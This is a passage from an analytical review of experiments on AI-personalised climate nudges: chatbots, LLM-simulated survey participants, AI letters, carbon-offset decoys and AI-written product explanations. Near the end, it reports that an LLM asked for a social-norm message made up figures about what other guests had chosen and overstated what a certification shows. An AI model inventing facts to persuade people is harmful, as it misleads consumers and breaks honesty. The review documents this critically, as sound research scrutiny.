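Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute much of the effect to emotional connection, and many participants did respond with feeling. One told the animal, "I feel so bad about the impact on your home". But participants' ratings fit this explanation poorly. They found the animal in the static story more likeable and more human than the one they could talk to, and the talking one less lifelike than the picture beside the scientific text. If liking the animal were what mattered, the static story should have worked at least as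 well as the conversation.

A simpler possibility is that the chat got people to make promises. "Yes, I'll skip the straw next time," one participant typed. Minutes later, participants answered questions about cutting down on single-use plastic and choosing refillable products. Someone who has just made a commitment may want to keep it, which would be a real effect, or may just want to give consistent answers or please the people who built the chatbot. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Policy support and willingness to share information did not change, which counts against a general wish to please, though both are less closely related to the conversation than the questions about plastic and refillable products.

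Another problem is that the regressions adjust for how likeable, lifelike and intelligent people found the animal and how much they empathised with it. People gave these ratings after the intervention, which had already affected some of the ratings. The adjustment therefore compares chatbot users and text readers who liked their animal equally well, and these groups may differ in other ways. Someone who warms to a seahorse after reading a dry scientific text may care more about wildlife than someone who needed a conversation to warm to it. This could bias the results in either direction. Adjusting for earlier intentions limits the bias, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that other specifications gave consistent results.

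The other problem is that the analysis leaves out between 13% and 24% of those recruited, depending on the outcome, compared with 6% in the first experiment. One rule excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes, which is much easier with a short text than with a three-round conversation. The people left in each condition may therefore be less similar than random assignment had made them.

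### Why one chatbot moved intentions and the other did not

Personal details can't explain the difference, because the chatbot that asked for them systematically was in the experiment with the weaker result. Several other things differed:

- The text to beat. OceanChat's main comparison was with a scientific excerpt, while the static statements in the first experiment were persuasive messages in their own right. This is probably not the main reason, since the first-person story, which was also written to persuade, hardly did better than the scientific excerpt.
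- The character. The first experiment used an ordinary chat window. An animal with a name, a voice and a grievance may make a conversation more gripping, even though its story alone did little.
- The questions. OceanChat measured intentions with two questions about plastic and refillable products, the very things people might promise the animal. The first experiment used four questions about doing more for the environment, which may have been harder to shift.
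- The analysis. Only OceanChat adjusted for ratings given after the intervention, and it lost more of its participants.

The narrow questions and the character are both plausible explanations, and no experiment has yet compared an ordinary chatbot with an animal one using the same messages and the same questions afterwards.

### Simulated participants changed their minds far more

Doudkin and colleagues also ran their experiment on simulated participants, which were LLMs told to answer as if they were particular people. One group had profiles copied from the real participants, and the other had profiles that a program assembled from lists of names, ages, careers, hobbies and views on climate change. Both groups answered the same questionnaires and were given the same statements or chats as the humans.

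The table shows the average change between the two questionnaires, as a percentage of the top of each scale.

| Outcome | Humans | LLMs with real people's profiles | LLMs with invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption scale | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Reported plastic use | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

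Intentions changed about 16 times as much in LLMs given real people's profiles as in the people themselves, and about 27 times as much in LLMs given invented profiles. With the adjusted figures, these ratios fall to about 8 and 11, so the LLMs still greatly overestimated the change in people.

The strangest result is in the last row. A short chat can't change how much plastic someone has already used, so the humans' answers stayed the same, but the LLMs' answers fell by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect the LLMs were biased towards socially desirable answers. In the published version of the paper, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), they call the overall mismatch a "synthetic persuasion paradox".

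The mismatch also affects how to read the paper's main regressions, which pool all three groups, so only about a third of their roughly 3,400 participants are human. In the pooled data, the personalised chat lowered intentions by 0.13 points compared with the static statement (p < 0.001), while the standard chat had no effect. The personalised chat raised belief in climate change by 1.5 points out of 100, and the standard chat raised it by 3.2. These figures are not evidence about people, and so do not show that personalisation backfires, because the regressions estimate one effect of each format for humans and LLMs together. The LLMs reacted much more strongly and can produce a significant result by themselves.

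### Choosing nudges by simulation

Simulation is attractive because it is cheap. A utility could test a thousand messages on simulated customers and send only the best to real customers, and researchers have already used simulated customers to design carbon-offset offers. Exaggerated effects need not matter for this purpose, because the best message would still rank first if every effect were ten times too large.

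The MIT results give little reason to trust the ranking, though. Across the four strategies, the average scores of humans and of LLMs with invented profiles after the intervention correlated at −0.91 for policy support and −0.89 for belief in climate change, so strategies that scored higher among the LLMs tended to score lower among humans. With only four strategies, neither correlation is statistically significant, and the strategies differed so little among humans that there was hardly a ranking to predict. Still, Doudkin and colleagues had predicted a significant positive correlation and did not find one.

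They had also run a preliminary study with 15,000 simulated participants before testing anything on people. They used its results and earlier research to choose four of eight options for the human study. Social norms, the idea behind the neighbour comparisons in home energy reports, was among those they dropped, so nobody knows how it would have done with the human participants. The danger of screening this way is that a nudge that fails in simulation is never tested on people, even though that test could show the simulation was wrong.

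Part of the trouble may be that LLMs are too easy to nudge. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that humans had played in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. Sometimes one basket is the default. Humans chose that basket 88% of the time when it was marked as the default and 51% of the time when it was not. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku behaved much like humans without the nudge, but with it they took the default almost every time. When the game suggested a basket at the start, humans took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%.

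Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove the problem. The error also varied too much to correct by shrinking every effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to the default about as much as humans did, and two models took a suggestion less often than humans did when it came after the player had already chosen. Cherep and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate particular people, so their results bear only indirectly on simulated surveys. The models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

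Other evidence is much more favourable to simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate such simulations, includes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. This is impressive, but the correlation could be this high even if every predicted effect were several times too large. Ranking 70 experiments on different subjects is also easier than ranking four versions of a chatbot that all talk about plastic.

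*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compares LLM-simulated participants with real ones in a task that involved judging the accuracy of political headlines. The simulations could recover whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups. Personalisation depends on that variation, so such simulations are of little use for deciding which household should get which message.

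LLMs do seem to simulate people better when they have better information about them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that the LLMs' changes of mind did not differ significantly from human ones only when the LLMs started from realistic opinions. The simulations got steadily worse as the starting opinions moved away from the human ones. The MIT figures are consistent with this. LLMs given real people's profiles came closer to the humans on intentions than those given invented profiles, but even they began at 0.77 on the rescaled intention measure, while the people they were imitating began at 0.71. Giving each LLM its human counterpart's first answers might have reduced the error.

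Simulated participants may be more useful for finding faults in a study than for predicting its results. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a method in which researchers read the LLMs' reasoning to check whether different demographic groups would understand a survey question as intended. Before launching OceanChat, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 100 LLMs chat with the sea creatures and another 300 review the conversations. They found flat storytelling and missed instructions from the reviews, and then worked on both.

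The same pre-test predicted people's answers poorly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the simulated answers on the sustainable consumption scale with those that people later gave, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. It was 0.38 for answers before the conversation, 0.24 for answers after it, and 0.45 for the change between them, which is the result that matters for choosing a nudge.

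## Whether personal details make AI-written climate messages work better

In climate communication, the study that best isolates the effect of personal details is an experiment with letters from the future, which found no gain from personalising the letters. A climate-advice chatbot had more promising results, but its designers gave it facts about climate actions as well as about its users, so the personal details may not be the cause.

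### A letter from one's own child

Parents may do more for the climate when they have their own child in mind. Fornwagner and Hauser (2022) found in an experiment that parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a letter written by an LLM could have a similar effect.

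The researchers recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under and showed them two visions of 2050. In one, the public had backed a package of climate policies, and in the other it had rejected them. The control group read both as bulleted status reports. A second group read letters in which GPT-4 presented the same content through the daily life of a stranger, who signed as "A Voice from the Future". A third group entered their child's name, age, gender and location, and GPT-4 wrote the letters as that child, now grown up.

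Afterwards, the parents rated their support for the policy package and could donate a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity.

| | Status report | Stranger's letter | Own child's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents analysed | 660 | 514 | 480 |
| Support for the policies (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Gave the bonus to charity | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
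| Likelihood of the good future (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |

Neither letter had a detectable effect on policy support or donations, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's (p = 0.68 for support and 0.82 for donations). The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.26 to 0.16 points for the difference in support, which rules out a gain much above d = 0.1. The donation result is less precise and compatible with a gain of up to about 7 percentage points.

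Both letters increased empathy (d of about 0.44 for the stranger's letter and 0.36 for the child's). Parents who scored one point higher on empathy supported the policies 0.52 points more on average. If empathy had caused that extra support, the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points, but they didn't raise it.

Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that reading about two contrasting futures may have made the good one seem harder to reach. Parents who read a letter did rate it as less likely, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letter and 0.30 after the child's. But each extra point of likelihood was associated with only 0.25 points more support, so this would explain a drop in support of only about 0.1 points. Perhaps people who already favour climate policy feel more empathy for future generations, in which case raising empathy might not change anyone's view of a tax.

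In a sample pair of letters, one is from a stranger and the other is from "Pat", a 35-year-old from Boston writing to "dad". Both describe the same solar panels, vertical gardens and butterflies. The stranger's postscript mentions community gatherings under newly planted trees, while Pat's mentions a wedding. GPT-4 had no information about why a parent might oppose the policies, so it could not answer those objections. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the apparent sender matters, but a poor test of whether tailored arguments work.

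Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had read both scenarios, as planned, which excluded 768 of the 2,422 who passed the other checks. If those 2,422 were evenly split between the arms, about 82% of the parents given the report qualified, compared with 64% of those given the stranger's letters and 59% of those given their child's. Parents who got through two long letters may have been more interested in the climate to begin with, which would make the letters seem more effective than they were. This bias can't easily explain the lack of effect on policy support, but it could account for part of the gain in empathy. The comparison between the stranger's and the child's letters is safer because those two groups lost similar shares of parents.

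### A chatbot that knew who rents and who drives

In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM more practical details. People who worry about the climate often overestimate the effect of small actions and underestimate the effect of large ones, and the best action depends on the person.

The sample consisted of 1,201 Americans whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change. All of them first answered questions about their age, politics, home, car and existing climate actions, and about common misconceptions. Chance then put them in one of four arms of about 300 people:

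- Personalised climate chatbot. The LLM, GPT-4.1, received the person's answers and a list of climate actions classified by their impact. Its instructions were to encourage effective actions that were feasible for that person, so it was not to promote heat pumps to someone who didn't own their home.
- Ordinary chatbot. This was the same LLM without the answers or the list.
- Web search. Participants looked for information on Google, with the AI summaries removed, and had to open at least five links.
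- No intervention. Participants went straight to the final questions.

Remshard and colleagues chose the personal questions carefully because they read the MIT experiment by Doudkin and colleagues as a warning that personalisation can backfire. However, most of the participants behind that result were simulated.

Everyone then rated how likely they were to take each of 14 climate actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating for high-impact actions.

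| Arm | Average intention | Personalised chatbot's lead | d | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 3.56 | | | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.43 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.077 |
| No intervention | 3.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.051 |
| Web search | 3.36 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.018 |

The p-values include Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. With three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. The personalised chatbot clearly beat web search. Its lead over no intervention had p = 0.025 before the correction and narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold after it. Its lead over the ordinary chatbot was not significant even before the correction.

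That last comparison matters most here, but it is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −0.01 to 0.27 points, so the true difference could be zero or larger than the observed lead over web search. An 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.14 would require about 1,600 people across the two chatbot arms, and the experiment had 602.

The two chatbots did not differ significantly, and Remshard and colleagues conclude from this that LLMs may motivate high-impact action in general, even without special instructions. This goes too far, because the ordinary chatbot's average was only 0.03 points above that of people who had no intervention (d of about 0.03). The averages fit better with something in the specialised chatbot having mattered, though they don't establish that either.

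Even if the specialised chatbot had clearly outperformed the ordinary one, that would not have shown that personal details made its messages more effective. The specialised chatbot had the user's answers, the list of actions and an instruction to encourage some of them, and no arm of the study had one of these without the others. Remshard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of climate knowledge. The ordinary chatbot could also personalise its advice if users mentioned details such as their car or their landlord.

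Users of the specialised chatbot were better at ranking the 14 actions by impact, and the knowledge list probably helped. Their rankings were off by 4.01 places on average, compared with 4.23 for users of the ordinary chatbot and 4.26 for people with no intervention. However, in a statistical test, better rankings did not account for the higher intentions. This slightly favours personalisation, since it suggests that learning which actions matter most was not what motivated people. But the chatbot's encouragement could explain the higher intentions just as well as its knowledge of users' circumstances.

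The way Remshard and colleagues scored intentions may also have favoured the personalised chatbot. They left out any action a person marked as "Not applicable" or already done, and people gave these answers after the chat. Suppose a tenant would rate two actions at 4 and a heat pump at 1, for an average of 3. If she learns from the chatbot that heat pumps are for owners, she may mark that item "Not applicable" instead, which raises her average to 4 although she is no more willing to do anything. Comparing how often people in each arm chose "Not applicable" would show whether this happened.

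### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Much of the optimism about AI personalisation outside climate research comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked early versions of ChatGPT to write messages suited to particular personalities or moral outlooks, then tested them on 1,788 people in seven experiments. Of 33 tests, 20 had significant results in the expected direction.

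In one experiment, 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches for climate action, each written for people who care most about a different moral value. Those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but there was no such pattern for care or purity. In a stricter experiment, 320 people each saw only one speech. They rated it more effective if it matched their politics, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would donate to the politician (p = 0.48).

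These experiments compare a speech that suits the reader with one written for somebody else. Choosing between a tailored household letter and the standard one is a different comparison, because the standard letter is written for everyone. The first study in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation. In it, people rated real political adverts as more persuasive if the text suited their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. Matz and colleagues accept that matched messages may seem effective partly because mismatched ones do badly.

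Matz and colleagues compared personalised and generic texts in their last experiment, but the texts advertised products. ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive personality trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised advert first were willing to pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one first. When everyone had seen both, the gap was $58 (d = 0.19). For Nike trainers there was no significant gain. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip leaves more room for personalisation, since an advert can offer nightlife to one reader and museums to another.

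Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested all three kinds of message in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. People read six short appeals for cancer charities and could share a real but small bonus of 10 cents among them. Some appeals were generic, some were written for the reader's combination of age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some for a different combination. An LLM wrote half of the appeals and humans wrote the rest.

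Personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals (d = 0.12, p = 0.01). This is a gain in behaviour, but it combines human and AI writing. The LLM's appeals were the same in both experiments, while the second used new human writers, who wrote personalised appeals for people like themselves, so the new writers may be responsible for some of the improvement.

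In the second experiment, participants rated the LLM's personalised appeals (4.93 out of 7) and generic appeals (4.94) almost equally persuasive. They rated appeals written for the wrong person lower, at 4.55. On these figures, if one profile in five were wrong, the average for personalised appeals would fall to 4.85, below that for generic ones.

A British study of climate policy, *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, found a similar imbalance. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) first asked a nationally representative sample to choose between messages assembled at random from set parts. The parts included an opening about jobs or energy security and policies such as bans, taxes or tax incentives for different sectors. They used the answers to identify the most popular parts overall and to train a statistical model to predict which parts a given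 person would like.

In a second experiment, with new participants, Sorace and colleagues compared a fixed message, the most popular combination, with messages assembled for each individual. The fixed message opened with energy security, offered tax incentives for sustainable buildings and renewable energy, and promised investment in new technology. It raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. They report that it was clearly more effective than the targeted messages, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action. Messages that the model predicted a person would dislike lowered support by more than messages it predicted they would like raised it.

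The result is surprising because climate policy should suit targeting well. People disagree about which policies they want, and a campaign can emphasise tax incentives to one voter and public investment to another. Sorace's earlier outline of the project, *Communicating Net Zero*, cited findings that micro-targeting can bring important advantages. But no LLM wrote these messages, so the study shows the limits of a model choosing among set parts, not those of an LLM free to write its own argument.

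Fixed messages can also be persuasive if they are well chosen. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans and found that six had significant effects. A utility that compares a tailored message with a randomly chosen fixed one will probably overestimate what tailoring adds.

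### Facts matter more than personal details in political persuasion

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 LLMs.

Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some LLMs the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with such information and demographic and political details. In the third, a separate model used all of this to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any experiment added more than one point.

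An LLM told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and personalisation added roughly a twentieth of that. Telling the LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personal details added about as much as one or two extra claims. Conversations moved people about three points or more further than a fixed 200-word message by the same LLM. That gain was much larger than the gain from personal details, and far larger than the gain from conversation in the MIT climate chats.

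The personalisation effect is very unlikely to be zero, given its confidence interval, but it is much too small for an experiment with a few hundred people per arm to detect. This may explain why smaller studies disagree.

Choosing a comparison after the fact can also make personalisation look effective. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin et al. found personalisation to be the most effective strategy in a later analysis of their three experiments on political persuasion. When they added a control group without personalised answers in a fourth experiment, there was no significant difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) counts among the evidence for personalised persuasion a well-known finding that tailored conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Yazan and colleagues point out that every conversation meant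 to change beliefs in that study was personalised, so nobody knows whether generic ones would have worked as well.

Personal details can even make a message less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to judge a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that argued against it. For some, the assistant explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale with these analogies than without them (p = 0.033). A version that combined personal analogies with a warm tone, including praise and emojis, lowered confidence about as much as the neutral version without analogies.

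The arguments were the same in every version, but the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods or budgets. Yazan and colleagues suspect that this extra text weakened the arguments. The 7-point loss is uncertain, because the experiment was too small to estimate an effect of that size well and the loss was no longer significant after adjusting for length and readability. People's decisions also did not differ detectably between arms. In every arm, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

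All of these experiments involved a single session, and personalisation might need longer to work. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an LLM for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. People's views of how competent, useful and close to them the LLM was changed mainly through repeated use, whether or not it was personalised, but personalisation made some difference to how they sought advice and shared information. Without a similar unpersonalised group, a study of weekly energy messages could easily credit personal details with an effect of regular contact.

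### Which details could still help

The best argument for personalisation is that most of these experiments used details that didn't change what the reader should do. A child's name or an analogy from someone's hobby has no bearing on whether a carbon tax is a good policy or how likely a flood is. Useful advice does depend on whether someone rents, drives or heats with gas. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when its explanations followed their own criteria for the decision, whereas an AI that copied their way of speaking had less influence. The Rome advert, which could offer different readers different weekends, also fits this pattern.

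Remshard and colleagues used practical details like these, and participants who talked to their personalised chatbot had the highest average pro-environmental intentions of the four arms. Because an LLM can tailor letters so cheaply, even a very small gain could be worthwhile.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues gave LLMs clearly relevant information, people's own reasons for their opinions, and still gained less than a point. An LLM can find out much of this during a conversation, so supplying it in advance adds little. If that explains the small gain, personal details may help more in letters, where the reader can't reply and the LLM knows only what the sender provides. But a letter also gives the reader no chance to correct a mistake. If the records show a tumble dryer that the household sold last year, a tip about it is worse than the standard one about washing at a lower temperature.

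Personal details therefore probably add almost nothing to a message's effect on opinions about policy. They could add more to the effect of practical household advice. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving two chatbots the same list of climate actions and the same instruction to encourage them, but telling only one about the user's home and car.

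## Simulated purchases: carbon offsets, coffee and hotels

Some researchers test AI-made nudges by asking people to choose between products instead of rating their intentions. In *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting* (2025), Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues used LLMs to arrange carbon-offset offers for individual air travellers, which did better than one arrangement for everyone in only three of five countries. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Halimeh, Jannach and Müller found that well-framed AI explanations made people more likely to choose greener coffees and hotels. They did not compare the LLM's text with fixed text, so the result is evidence for the effect of framing but not of AI writing.

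### Choices instead of ratings

A simulated purchase makes people choose one option, such as a hotel, and turn down the others, whereas on a rating scale they can give the highest score to flying less, offsetting and buying recycled packaging without considering what they would give up. Simulated purchases also give results that are easier to interpret, because the share of people who chose something means more to a business than a tenth of a point on a scale.

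People can rate an explanation as more helpful without it much affecting what they choose. Halimeh and colleagues found that people whose explanations simply mentioned a product's green credentials rated the explanations 0.47 points more helpful for choosing, on a seven-point scale, than did people whose explanations left the credentials out. But they were hardly more likely to choose a green product.

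A survey choice in which nobody pays or receives anything only shows what people say they would do. For carbon offsets, people can say they would pay far more than they actually do. Rodemeier (2025) worked with a German online supermarket for *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*. The shop let customers offset their grocery delivery, normally at 24 cents for 2.4 kg of carbon dioxide. In a survey, its customers said they would pay €238 per tonne on average, while Rodemeier's highest estimate from real purchases was €16 per tonne.

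Airline passengers rarely pay for offsets either. *Willingness-to-pay for carbon dioxide offsets* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) examined 63,520 bookings with a European airline. Customers offset 4.46% of them, according to Skift's *Flyers Not Willing to Pay Extra for Green Travel on Airlines*. Skift puts the average willingness to pay at around €1, compared with a carbon price of more than €90 a tonne in the EU's emissions trading system in December 2021.

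Exaggeration matters less when comparing two nudges, because people in both arms exaggerate. But the difference between the arms may also shrink once people have to pay.

### How a decoy steers a choice

A decoy is an option that a seller adds to make another option look better. Suppose a flight emits 400 kg of carbon dioxide per passenger and the airline offers these offsets:

| Offer | Carbon dioxide offset | Price |
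|---|---|---|
| Half the flight | 200 kg | €6 |
| Whole flight | 400 kg | €12 |
| Decoy | 300 kg | €14 |

The decoy costs €2 more than the whole-flight offer and offsets 100 kg less. It also costs more than the half-flight offer, but offsets more. Passengers can therefore easily see that the whole-flight offer is better than the decoy, but not whether the half-flight offer is. If 20 in 100 passengers offset the whole flight without the decoy and 26 in 100 do with it, that is a decoy effect, which psychologists also call the attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) describes it as a violation of rational choice theory, because adding an option should not make an existing one more popular.

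A decoy is a nudge because the original offers keep their prices and passengers can still decline them all. But it does not necessarily make more people offset. If the six extra passengers would otherwise have bought the half-flight offer, the airline offsets another 1,200 kg but the share of passengers who offset stays the same. That share rises only if the decoy leads some people to offset who would otherwise have bought nothing.

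One reason to expect personalisation to help is that the best decoy may differ between travellers. For someone on a tight budget, the airline could offer 150 kg for €8 to make 200 kg for €6 look like a bargain. But the same decoy could lead someone who was ready to offset the whole flight to offset only half of it.

Decoys may not work as well outside experiments. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect does not typically occur when people taste a drink, or when they judge a hotel room's quality from a photo instead of a number, and questions its practical importance. A decoy can even draw attention to a rival option's advantage. Decoys are fairly promising for carbon offsets, since a passenger sees little more than a price and a quantity.

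However, buyers may not care much about how much carbon an offset covers. In Rodemeier's experiment with more than 250,000 customers, demand for the 24-cent offset did not rise when it covered four times as much carbon. Customers saw only one offer at a time, and a list might make them pay more attention to the amounts. Still, a decoy that is worse mainly because it offsets less carbon will have little effect on people who ignore that difference.

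### Decoys chosen for each traveller

Maksimenko and colleagues used LLMs to imitate human decisions and to choose decoys that suited each traveller's profile. The LLMs replaced the large record of people's choices from different sets of offers that this would normally require. The method depends on the LLMs imitating people well, which the simulated participants in the MIT climate experiment did not do.

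They used 3,495 survey responses from China, Germany, India, Singapore and the United States to compare the personalised decoys with a uniform design, which used the same decoy settings for everyone. This tests personalisation more directly than the Tsinghua survey, where the group without AI suggestions got no advice. It also tests a different kind of personalisation, because the LLM tailored the set of options rather than a persuasive message.

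The personalised decoys raised offsetting rates by 3–7% in Germany, Singapore and the United States. There was no gain in China or India.

Maksimenko and colleagues made a broader claim in the abstract of the paper's first version, in August 2025. They reported that personalised nudges were more effective than uniform ones, without mentioning any exceptions among the five countries, and put the benefit at an extra 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They attributed most of the improvement to sceptical travellers with little trust in offset programmes. In the October revision, they limited the claim to three countries. The correction is important because the two countries without a gain are the most populous in the world.

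Neither abstract makes clear whether "3-7%" means percentage points or a relative increase. At the airline that Berger and colleagues studied, where customers offset 4.46% of bookings, an increase of 5 percentage points would raise that share to 9.46%, while a relative increase of 5% would raise it to only 4.68%. Readers can't work out which is meant from the 2.3 million tonnes without knowing which flights the estimate covers and how much of each flight's emissions a buyer offsets.

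The country results may also be imprecise. An even split would give about 700 responses per country. If each person made one choice, half saw the personalised design and half the uniform one, and 40% of the uniform group chose to offset, a country's sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 10 percentage points. Smaller gains would often be missed. Several choices per person would improve the precision, but a lack of gains in China and India would still not prove that personalised decoys can't work there.

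If the difference between countries is real, it may be because the LLMs imitate some countries' travellers better than others, or because the uniform decoy already suited most people in China and India. A simple division between Western and Asian travellers does not fit the results, because Singapore was among the countries with a gain.

Tailoring messages to the country might achieve much of what tailoring them to the person does. The Environmental Defense Fund describes research on offset offers that used fixed wording to appeal to cultural values. The most effective wording in the United States produced a gain of 4.5% there, and it differed from the most effective wording in India. An airline could use one message per country without knowing anything about the passenger.

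The gain from personalisation also depends on the quality of the uniform decoy, since a single well-chosen decoy might have worked as well as personalised ones. Airlines can also use other fixed nudges, such as defaults. Berger et al. (2022), in *Large but Diminishing Effects of Climate Action Nudges under Rising Costs*, studied defaults using real offset payments by 11,159 customers of a large European airline. The defaults had large effects, which diminished as offsetting became more expensive. An airline choosing between nudges would need to compare personalised decoys with defaults as well as with a uniform decoy.

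### AI-written reasons to choose a coffee or a hotel

Halimeh and colleagues used an LLM to write the short explanations that online shops put beside recommended products. They recruited 529 people through the online platform Prolific for two studies, with 262 choosing an instant coffee and 267 choosing a hotel in Vienna. Both studies went like this:

1. Participants selected the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a swimming pool, and ranked them by importance.
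2. A program found four products that matched the person's most important wishes equally well. Two had a green attribute, which was eco-friendly packaging for coffee and an environmental certificate for hotels. The other two did not.
3. The LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a two-sentence explanation of each product for that person.
4. Participants chose the product they found most appealing and would consider buying or booking in real life.

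The way the LLM explained the two greener products was assigned at random. The table gives the results of both studies together and summarises the wording used for a Green Key-certified hotel.

| Arm | Green part of the explanation | People | Chose a greener product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | None | 134 | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | We recommend it for its Green Key certification | 131 | 54% |
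| Positive framing | Its certification means that it reduces environmental harm | 134 | 69% |
| Social norm | Many guests booking in this area chose it for its certification | 130 | 67% |

Half of the products were green, so the 51% in the first arm is about what random choice would produce. Framing raised the share by 15 percentage points over plain disclosure, and the social norm raised it by 13. Both differences were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the shares alone, run from about 3 to 27 points for framing and from 1 to 25 for the norm. A standard conversion of the adjusted results gives a d of about 0.44 for framing and 0.31 for the norm, so both effects look larger than the gain of about 0.18 from the AI suggestions at Tsinghua.

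Plain disclosure raised the share by 3 points, which was not significant. The interval runs from about −9 to 15 points, so a modest effect remains possible. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that their findings hold for both routine and important purchases, but with about 65 people per arm in each study, they could have missed a considerable difference between the two kinds of purchase.

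In the three arms with green information, the greener products also carried a visual badge. The badge can't explain why framing beat plain disclosure, because both arms had it. But Halimeh and colleagues added the badge after a pilot study of 40 people suggested that text alone had much weaker effects. The same wording may therefore have a weaker effect in a shop without badges.

Halimeh and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that how green information is presented matters more than whether it is included. But the framed explanations also contained more information. For plain disclosure, the researchers prompted the LLM to name the green attribute "without explaining it". For framing, they prompted it to say what the attribute meant for the world, the user or the future. Someone who had never heard of Green Key could learn from the framed version why the certificate mattered. The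 extra information is a less convincing explanation for the coffee results, since most people already know what recyclable packaging is.

### What the accuracy checks covered

An LLM can easily invent an environmental benefit, so after the studies Halimeh and colleagues used a second LLM, GPT-5.2, to check each of the 790 explanations that contained green information against the product's verified attribute. It judged 99.2% to be supported. The other six were too specific, such as the claim that recyclable packaging "will be recycled". Two researchers checked 59 explanations by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on nearly all of them.

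The audit's standard was lenient. According to one framed example, the hotel's certificate means the hotel is "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which is much more than a certificate can establish. The LLM wrote about 270 framed explanations, and the audit faulted only six in total, framed or not, so most claims like this must have passed.

The audit also did not check claims about other customers. The prompt for the social norm called for "a concrete behavioral observation" about what similar guests had done, but supplied only the participant's preferences and the product's attributes. The LLM had no booking records, so it had to make up how popular the certified hotels were. The 67% therefore measures responses to an invented norm. A hotel site would need real figures, and these could be much less persuasive. If only 5% of guests had chosen a hotel for its certificate,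 telling customers so might put them off.

### An easy choice, and no fixed text

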